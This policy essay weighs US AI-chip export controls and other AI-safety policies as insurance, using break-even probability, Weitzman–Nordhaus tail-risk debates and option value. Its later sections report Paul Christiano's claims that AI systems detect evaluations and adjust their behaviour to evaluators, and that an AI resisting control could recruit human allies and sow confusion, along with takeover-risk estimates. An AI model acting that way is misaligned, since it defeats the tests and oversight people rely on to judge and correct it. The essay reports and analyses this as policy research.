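The April 2025 licence requirement surprised Nvidia. The company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025). Adding the three figures would overstate the loss, because some of the written-off chips would have produced the missing revenue.

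*NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025) reports that Nvidia's management valued the Chinese market it could no longer serve at $50 billion. In the quarter ending October 2026, Nvidia kept about two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit. At that margin, sales of $50 billion a year would yield roughly $33 billion in profit. This is a high estimate of the loss for a market of that size, because Nvidia would not win every sale, but the market may have grown since 2025.

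Nvidia's actual loss has probably been much smaller while chips have been scarce. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. It expected $130 billion in the next quarter without counting on sales to China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). If other customers will buy every chip Nvidia can produce, losing Chinese customers changes who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. The loss would grow if the shortage ended and Nvidia had spare capacity.

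The Cairo Review essay puts the wider cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and warns that companies will have less to spend on research for years. Nvidia's accounts do not support that warning for Nvidia itself. Its quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, so it could have spent much more on research. Other companies depend more on China. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from there, and the MATCH Act would reduce those sales.

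Research on earlier controls suggests that the losses can be large. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers appeared on US restriction lists. The researchers collected the listings by hand and matched them with records of which companies sold to which customers. They compared affected suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry at the same time, to separate the effect of the listings from general market changes.

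Affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to expected returns. The total fall was worth $130 billion, or $857 million per supplier. Revenue, profitability and employment also declined, and banks became less willing to lend to the suppliers. Capital spending, however, did not decline significantly. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a related study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower returns.

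The $130 billion is a one-off fall in share values, equivalent to about $6.5 billion a year at a 5% return. It reflects what investors expected to lose, and some of that money would have gone to foreign competitors. The study also covers restrictions on particular Chinese customers, mostly before AI chips became so scarce. It is strong evidence that export controls can harm American suppliers, but it doesn't measure what the AI chip controls cost in 2026.

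Crosignani and colleagues acknowledge that a country might still have a net gain from export controls. They cite one economic model in which broad semiconductor restrictions increase the welfare of the country imposing them. For a net gain, the other benefits would have to exceed the costs found in their own study.

### Whether the controls speed up China's chipmaking

Export controls can encourage Chinese companies to replace American products. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the restriction lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more after the restrictions began. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought more ASML machines until the Dutch government imposed its own restrictions under American pressure.

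*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, also cites research showing that the Chinese government responded with subsidies for domestic innovation. This supports the argument that controls speed up self-supply. But the products that firms buy from new Chinese suppliers may not be as good, and the subsidies may not produce working chips.

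The gap in production remains large. If a million H200s have four times the computing power of China's AI chip output in 2026, that output is equivalent to about 250,000 H200s. Chinese factories would have to produce five times as much to make up for not importing a million H200s. The controls could therefore restrict China's computing power for years, even if they made its chip production grow faster.

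Banning the sale of Nvidia chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, whom they would struggle to supply without imported advanced chipmaking machines. Fist and colleagues therefore want to tighten controls on both chips and equipment. But the equipment controls would also bring more customers to Chinese equipment makers, and if those companies learned to build advanced machines, the United States would lose much of its influence.

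Supporters of selling H200s hoped the chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The 2026 sales were a poor test of this because Beijing held up import approvals, Nvidia paused production, and licensed sales later stopped. Chinese chipmakers also had other reasons to expand, including years of earlier controls, government support and growing demand. Even if their output had slowed after the January rule, it would be hard to attribute the change to H200s.

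The delay in Beijing's approvals shows one weakness in the plan, which is that a foreign seller cannot make Chinese companies dependent on its chips if their government restricts purchases to help domestic suppliers. H200s might still reduce demand for Chinese chips if officials allowed enough of them into the country. Neither side can use the H200 decision as proof until someone compares Chinese companies that received H200s with similar companies that did not, and measures how many domestic chips each bought afterwards.

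Faster Chinese production mainly hurts the United States, since it takes future customers from American companies and makes later controls less effective. The effect on the world as a whole is mixed, because China may waste money duplicating factories that already exist elsewhere, but buyers could gain from more competition and less reliance on Taiwan.

### Retaliation and the prospects for an agreement

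China can respond with its own export restrictions. The Cairo Review essay includes China's bans on critical minerals and rare earths among the costs of the chip controls. It expected electric-vehicle makers and others to stop production in the short term, and Western countries to spend heavily on new supply chains later. China and the United States were also in a tariff dispute in the spring of 2025, so the chip controls can't account for all of that damage. But a cost estimate that includes only lost chip sales is incomplete.

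The dispute continued in July 2026, when American lawmakers added the three chip measures to the defence bill and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The November rule could also strain relations with other countries, because it includes a warning that the United States may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on those that tolerate evasion.

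According to the Cairo Review essay, the controls make an international system for AI safety impossible, because China has to be part of one. The essay also warns that a race for decisive military advantage could tempt either side to attack the other's data centres. China might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were about to use chips made in Taiwan to develop much more powerful AI.

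The evidence suggests that export controls do not rule out all cooperation. American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, well over a year after the controls took effect. The US and Chinese governments planned a dialogue on AI risk for September 2026. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump that month over his dealings with President Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026), but the two presidents still met.

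However, voluntary commitments and meetings are much easier to achieve than a binding limit on training. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should accept a limit while the United States is trying to extend its lead. The leverage that Fist and colleagues hope for could work if Washington offered to relax some controls in return for a limit. A law that fixed the controls for 18 months would make that offer harder to deliver quickly.

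The risk of war is even harder to include in the calculation. Suppose a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10 trillion. If export controls raised the probability of war by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year. If they deterred China and lowered the probability by the same amount, the benefit would be just as large. Nobody can reliably measure a change that small, yet it could outweigh the known losses in sales.

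### Export controls in the eight futures

As before, Chinese retaliation counts as a cost of the policy, even in a future that starts out calm.

| Future | Result for the United States | Result for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, calm relations, compute still a bottleneck | Probable loss, small while chips are scarce | Probable loss |
| Alignment easy, hostile relations, compute still a bottleneck | Possible gain from military advantage | Depends mainly on the effect on the risk of war |
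| Alignment hard, calm relations, compute still a bottleneck | Gain if developers use the time for safety; loss if controls prevent an agreement | The same, plus the losses to Chinese users |
| Alignment hard, hostile relations, compute still a bottleneck | Gain if a lead allows more caution; loss if it speeds up the race | The same, with the risk of war more important |
| Any of the four, compute no longer a bottleneck | Smaller benefits, with many of the same costs | Smaller benefits, with many of the same costs |

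If alignment is easy and relations are calm, the United States gives up sales to protect itself from a country that poses little military threat. While chips are scarce and other customers buy all that Nvidia makes, the loss may be close to zero, and American users might even gain from having more chips available. But Chinese retaliation could outweigh that gain at any time, and the shortage may not last. If chips become plentiful, the lost profit could approach the $33 billion a year calculated above, not counting equipment makers' losses.

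In a hostile future with easy alignment, the controls are much more likely to pass the test for the United States. An annual cost of $33 billion is a few per cent of American defence spending, and someone who expects a serious conflict could reasonably pay that to delay China's military use of AI. That person would also have to believe that the delay mattered and that China would not do more damage by retaliating. For the world, the controls would pass only if they made war less likely or less destructive, or prevented enough criminal misuse of AI to make up for their costs.

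If a small number of chips becomes enough to train a powerful model, export controls will no longer keep China from developing one. They could still limit how many copies of the model China runs, since serving millions of users takes many chips. This gives export controls more lasting value than a reporting threshold that misses small training runs. The controls would also lose value if China made enough advanced chips of its own, and by then American companies might have permanently lost their Chinese customers.

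If alignment is hard, export controls may not help. A longer American lead could let developers move chips from building more capable models to safety research, as Fist and colleagues recommend, but the controls do not require this. During a shortage, keeping chips from China also leaves more for leading American developers, who could use them to build dangerous systems sooner. If those developers are the most likely to lose control of a model, the extra computing power that would be a benefit if alignment were easy becomes a danger.

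China might respond to the controls by cutting safety tests to catch up, and American developers might do the same as the gap narrows. The controls could also persuade Chinese leaders that any proposal to slow AI development is another attempt to hold their country back. Insurance should at least help when the harm is real, but these controls could make things worse in some of the scenarios where protection is most needed.

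Export controls therefore fail the no-regrets test for the United States. They probably lose money when alignment is easy and relations are calm, and they may also do harm when alignment is hard. They are not reliably low-regrets either, if that means low-cost, because their cost could rise from almost nothing during a shortage to tens of billions of dollars a year. An American who is confident that relations will be hostile, compute will stay scarce and retaliation will be limited could still expect the controls to pay for themselves, even if misaligned AI poses no danger.

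The controls are further from passing the test for the world as a whole, because Chinese companies' losses count too. The best argument that they benefit the world is that they prevent a war or allow a safer approach to advanced AI, but they could instead make war more likely or the approach less safe.

Some parts of the policy are more likely to pass than the whole. Stopping new H200 production for China while memory is scarce would cost Nvidia little, and could leave the world with more computing power if the memory went into better chips. It might pass for the United States if Beijing did not retaliate, but only while the shortage lasted. The MATCH Act is a larger commitment because equipment makers would lose sales immediately in return for limits on Chinese production over several years. Congress is considering it in the same package as the Blackwell ban and chip tracking, but each measure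 needs its own estimate of what it adds to existing rules.

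## When a policy that fails the test is still worth buying as insurance

Nobody has shown that any of the three chip policies would bring a net benefit if alignment proves easy. A government might still adopt one as insurance, accepting a net loss in that scenario in exchange for protection in the harmful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the harm is.

### The break-even probability

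Suppose a policy costs c, after side benefits, whether or not the harm comes. Let p be the probability of the harmful scenario without the policy, L the loss it would cause, and q the chance that the policy would prevent that loss. In the harmless scenario the policy loses c. In the harmful one it still costs c but avoids a loss of qL on average. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives an expected net benefit of

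(1 − p) × (−c) + p × (qL − c) = pqL − c

so the policy pays when

p ≥ c / (qL)

The table works this out for some invented figures.

| | Cost c | Loss L | Chance q | qL | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap policy | $100 million | $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | 10% |
| Expensive policy | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | None: it never pays |
| Expensive policy, larger loss | $20 billion | $100 trillion | 1% | $1 trillion | 2% |

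The expensive policy is ten times as likely to work as the cheap one but costs 200 times as much. It is never worth buying against a $1 trillion loss, because it costs $20 billion and provides only $10 billion of expected protection even if the harm is certain. Against a $100 trillion loss, a little less than the world produces in a year, it is worth its cost if the chance of harm is at least 2%. The chip policies have a similar range of costs, from a few million dollars a year for a narrow reporting rule to perhaps $33 billion for export controls once chips are plentiful.

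The cost and the probability must cover the same period. An analyst who compares one year's cost with the risk over a decade will make almost any policy look cheap.

### The chance that the policy works

Forecasters publish estimates of p, but hardly anyone publishes an estimate of q, which matters just as much. If q were 1% instead of 0.1%, the cheap policy would be worth buying at only a 1% chance of harm, while at a q of 0.01% it would be worth buying only if the harm were certain. Two people who agreed on the danger, the cost and the loss could therefore still disagree about the policy because they estimated q differently.

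The probability q is hard to estimate because a policy for slowing AI development has to succeed at several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitoring system is ready in time, a 40% chance that officials then recognise the danger, a 50% chance that they act, a 20% chance that rival countries cooperate, and a 50% chance that researchers use the extra time to solve the problem. Multiplying these gives a q of 1%. Halving every guess would make q 32 times smaller, or about 0.03%.

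Those guesses are for a whole system. If a chip registry raised the chance of rivals' cooperation from 20% to 22%, it would raise the total from 1% to 1.1%, so its own q would be 0.1%. A measure that made the danger worse would have a negative q and could never be worth buying as insurance. Export controls might do this by speeding up a race.

Researchers could test some of the steps. Fist and colleagues propose a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters of chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats. The results would show how well verification works against determined opponents, but not whether a government would act on evidence of cheating.

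### Greenhouse insurance

Economists made the same kind of argument about climate change soon after the no-regrets slogan appeared. *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (Manne and Richels, 1992) used a computer model called Global 2100 to estimate what limits on carbon dioxide would cost each region of the world. It concluded that cutting emissions was only one possible response, and it looked for the cheapest combination of emission cuts, new technology and research to reduce scientific uncertainty. Research belongs in the package because a government that learns the danger is small can stop paying for the rest. Research on how hard alignment is would be valuable for the same reason.

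In a later modelling study, *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences*, Yohe considered whether the small chance of calamitous climate change justified buying some "insurance" against it.

People often pay more for insurance than the average loss it covers, because a dollar matters more to someone who has lost nearly everything. The break-even formula leaves out this risk aversion. Economists often represent it by scoring a level of consumption C as −1/C. On that scale, a disaster that destroys half of everyone's consumption counts for twice its monetary value, and one that destroys 90% counts for ten times. If the premium is small, the break-even probability falls by the same factors.

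### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the chance of ruin

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the worst outcomes could dominate a calculation of expected harm. He was concerned with "fat tails", probabilities that shrink only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. People learn how likely ordinary outcomes are by seeing many of them, but they have seen few or no extreme ones. Weitzman showed that, under certain standard assumptions, this ignorance makes the tail so fat that harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. The expected harm then has no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one, and the answer depends on where the analyst sets it. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

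In one of Weitzman's examples, a society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of ruin. The society values its survival at 1,000 times a year's consumption. Ruin scores 0 and survival scores 1,001 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a share of its normal level. At normal consumption (C = 1), survival scores 1,000, and a 0.5% chance of ruin lowers the expected score to 995. The society would be equally well off with no risk and a sixth of its normal consumption, which also scores 995 (1,001 − 6). If it valued its survival at only 100 times a year's consumption, roughly the figure Weitzman gives for one human life, it would give up a third.

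But the example assumes that the payment removes all the risk. If it removed only a thousandth of it, the society would give up about 0.5% of its consumption instead of 83%, which for the whole world would still be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Weitzman named the key questions as how much a programme to slim the tail would cost (c) and how much of the tail it would remove (q).

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. If the harm of zero consumption is unlimited, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit the Earth. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, their size should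 not affect what a government does, because q in the break-even formula is then zero and no value of L can make up for that.

The two economists also disagreed about the evidence. Weitzman drew on 22 studies to suggest a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C, though he called these estimates unbelievably crude. Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper ends of separate studies exaggerates the extremes. He also argued from ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming.

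Nordhaus then examined falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The distribution had a fairly fat tail, but the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than they usually are. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a disaster with no precedent, because the data include only countries that survived.

Weitzman was later more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular theorem (Weitzman 2011). Those ideas held up better in the exchange with Nordhaus than the claim of unlimited expected harm. An analyst who ignores extreme outcomes can go badly wrong, but a large possible loss does not by itself show that a policy is worth its price. Both economists thought the problem went beyond the climate. Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus's included "robotic enslavement",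 though in 2009 Weitzman thought climate change was a much more serious danger.

### Building before the danger is clear

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open. Suppose the owner of a valley is considering flooding it for a reservoir but expects to learn more about what the valley is worth. Flooding the valley now has an extra cost, because the owner can't undo it. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value". It exists even if the owner is not risk-averse, as long as they might learn something that would change the decision.

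Preparing the tools to slow AI could have option value because they take years to build. Suppose, again with invented figures, that preparing them costs $100 million now and using them would cost $20 billion later. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and expects to find out before it has to decide whether to use them. If the danger is real, a slowdown has a 1% chance of preventing a $10 trillion loss, which gives it an expected benefit of $100 billion.

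A government that slowed development immediately would lose about $10 billion on average, because it would pay $20 billion for a 10% chance of a $100 billion benefit. One that prepared nothing would have no slowdown to order when the answer came. One that prepared and waited would pay the $20 billion only if it proved necessary, for an expected gain of

10% × ($100 billion − $20 billion) − $100 million = $7.9 billion

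Preparation is worth most while the danger is still unclear. If everyone already knew that AI was safe, there would be nothing to prepare for. If the danger became obvious only a year before it arrived, it would be too late to begin preparations that take three years.

Some of the preparation is fairly cheap. Fist and colleagues estimate that an ideal cluster for developing verification technology might cost tens of millions of dollars. They compare such work to Project Vela, an American research programme for checking whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

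The gain also depends on whether the government learns the truth in time. If a real danger had only a one-in-ten chance of becoming clear soon enough, the expected gain would fall from $7.9 billion to $700 million. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* describes Nordhaus as confident that people will learn enough about the climate to update policy before the worst happens. Weitzman was less sure, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions already in the air.

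AI may give less warning. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Christiano said that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A dangerous model might therefore pass the test meant to trigger government action.

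### Where the comparison with fire insurance breaks down

Unlike fire insurance, a chip policy comes with no contract guaranteeing that it will pay out, or in this case work, when a government needs it. Christiano told the same audience that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and confuse people about what was happening. The public might not know whether a shutdown was a response to dangerous AI or an abuse of government power. Officials might hesitate for the same reason, and the shutdown could fail even if all the equipment worked.

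Householders also pay their own premiums, so they have a reason not to buy too much cover. A government that restricts chips can put much of the burden on chipmakers, foreign customers and people who would have benefited from faster AI progress. It may therefore buy protection that those groups would reject. A government could also buy too little. If a country paid the whole $100 million for the cheap policy but counted only a quarter of the worldwide loss, its break-even probability would rise from 10% to 40%, and each country might then leave the purchase to others.

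Unlike a fire insurance policy, a system that can locate and restrict computing power could be used against others. A president might use it to favour friendly companies or shut down a critic's data centre. The analyst should add the expected harm from misuse to the premium. A 1% chance of misuse that cost $10 billion would double the cheap policy's cost to $200 million and raise its break-even probability to 20%. Misuse would also make people less likely to believe a genuine warning later, which would reduce q.

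A homeowner can cancel insurance next year, but a government may find it much harder to dismantle an agency with staff, suppliers and political supporters, or to remove a feature it has already required manufacturers to build into chips. Suppose the cheap policy cost $100 million a year, and the danger would either arrive in the first year or not at all. If officials kept the system for twenty years, it would cost $2 billion, twice what its protection could ever be worth.

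Option value is therefore a reason to prepare early, but also a reason against permanent controls. Weitzman saw the same conflict in climate policy. Carbon dioxide builds up and is very hard to remove, but money spent on clean energy is also hard to recover if the investment proves unnecessary. Prototypes and trained staff keep more choices open than a control system that already covers every chip. An expiry date also helps, provided legislators are willing to let the law lapse.

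### When the loss is almost unlimited

A sceptic may object that the insurance argument can justify anything, because the break-even probability falls towards zero if advocates make L large enough. If L is the death of everyone alive and the loss of all their possible descendants, even a very expensive policy with a tiny chance of working seems worth buying.

One reply is that even a very large loss L is finite, so it can justify a modest budget without justifying an unlimited one. *Once In A Centillion Years* puts the chance of an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs at one in 100 million a year. Even if such a strike would cost $1 quadrillion, removing the risk would be worth only $10 million a year, before any allowance for risk aversion. The US government was spending about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids when that article appeared.

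A large loss also counts against policies that might cause it. Suppose an export control had a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.2% chance of causing one, for example by leading a rival to cut its safety tests. A larger loss L would then make the control look worse. The sceptic's objection is strongest against advocates who count only the disasters their policy might prevent.

Money is limited too, and each danger on Weitzman's list could claim most of the budget if its advocates considered it alone.

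Weitzman's argument rules out treating every small, uncertain probability as zero, because the choice of cutoff would then determine the result. Some well-informed people also think the danger from AI is quite likely, so the main dispute in AI policy is not over one-in-a-billion chances.

### Ten per cent in a year, or no number at all

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions people make now. Anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person against the US military.

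In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down. Christiano also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. The higher risk figure is better for judging a slowdown, because the lower one already reflects some precautions.

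In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called AI transformative and took seriously the possibility that it would automate AI research, but they expected people and organisations to limit how fast it changes society and gave no probability of a takeover. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which traces the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction. That history may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

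Much of the disagreement concerns what recent progress means. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems produced in about a month helped change Christiano's view. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks like these, where a computer can check the answer, and open-ended work such as deciding what to research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If new models start to write papers that expert reviewers accept, the case for a low probability of AI takeover will be much weaker.

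The IPCC calls disputes like this deep uncertainty. Its definition, quoted in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, covers cases where experts can't agree on how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The break-even formula can still help, because people don't have to agree on p if their estimates are all on the same side of the threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.5% could both support a policy that breaks even at 0.1%, but they would disagree about one that breaks even at 2%.

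However, a high estimate of p does not automatically favour chip policies. If takeover is likely within a year, machinery that takes three years to build will probably arrive too late, so the forecast that raises p also lowers q. Constantin reports that Christiano's priority is instead for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Better security would make any later slowdown for safety more likely to succeed, because an adversary would be less able to steal the companies' work and race ahead.

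### Spending the money on resilience

Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences, including alignment. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as society's ability to keep adapting to AI as it spreads. This includes repairing vulnerable software, better preparing hospitals for an epidemic, and making services easier to restore after an attack.

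They argue in part that restrictions won't hold. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a government that relies on keeping AI away from dangerous people will eventually need other defences. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and openly released models are only about eight months behind the leading ones, which gives this argument some support.

Resilience also has a lower premium because it is useful even if AI never becomes dangerous. Fist and colleagues recommend spending $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens in wastewater, travellers and clinics. If the system prevented an average of $60 million a year of harm from natural outbreaks, its net cost would be only $20 million a year. For the same q and L, that benefit would cut its break-even probability to a quarter. If it prevented more than $80 million a year of such harm in every scenario, it would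 be a no-regrets policy and wouldn't need the insurance argument.

Resilience is also harder to misuse than a system for controlling chips. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for resilience partly because of the downsides of restricting what companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for it. A politician who gives up on chip controls may therefore spend the money on something else.

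The comparison depends on whether people could recover from the harm. Better-defended computers and hospitals would help against criminals using AI, and might delay a system trying to escape control. But if Christiano is right about what a takeover would mean, the damage may be impossible to repair, and resilience could have a very low q in the case that matters most. Fist and colleagues want to pay for both kinds of protection. They argue that stronger defences could let AI become more capable before a slowdown was necessary, which would give governments longer to build the means to carry one out.
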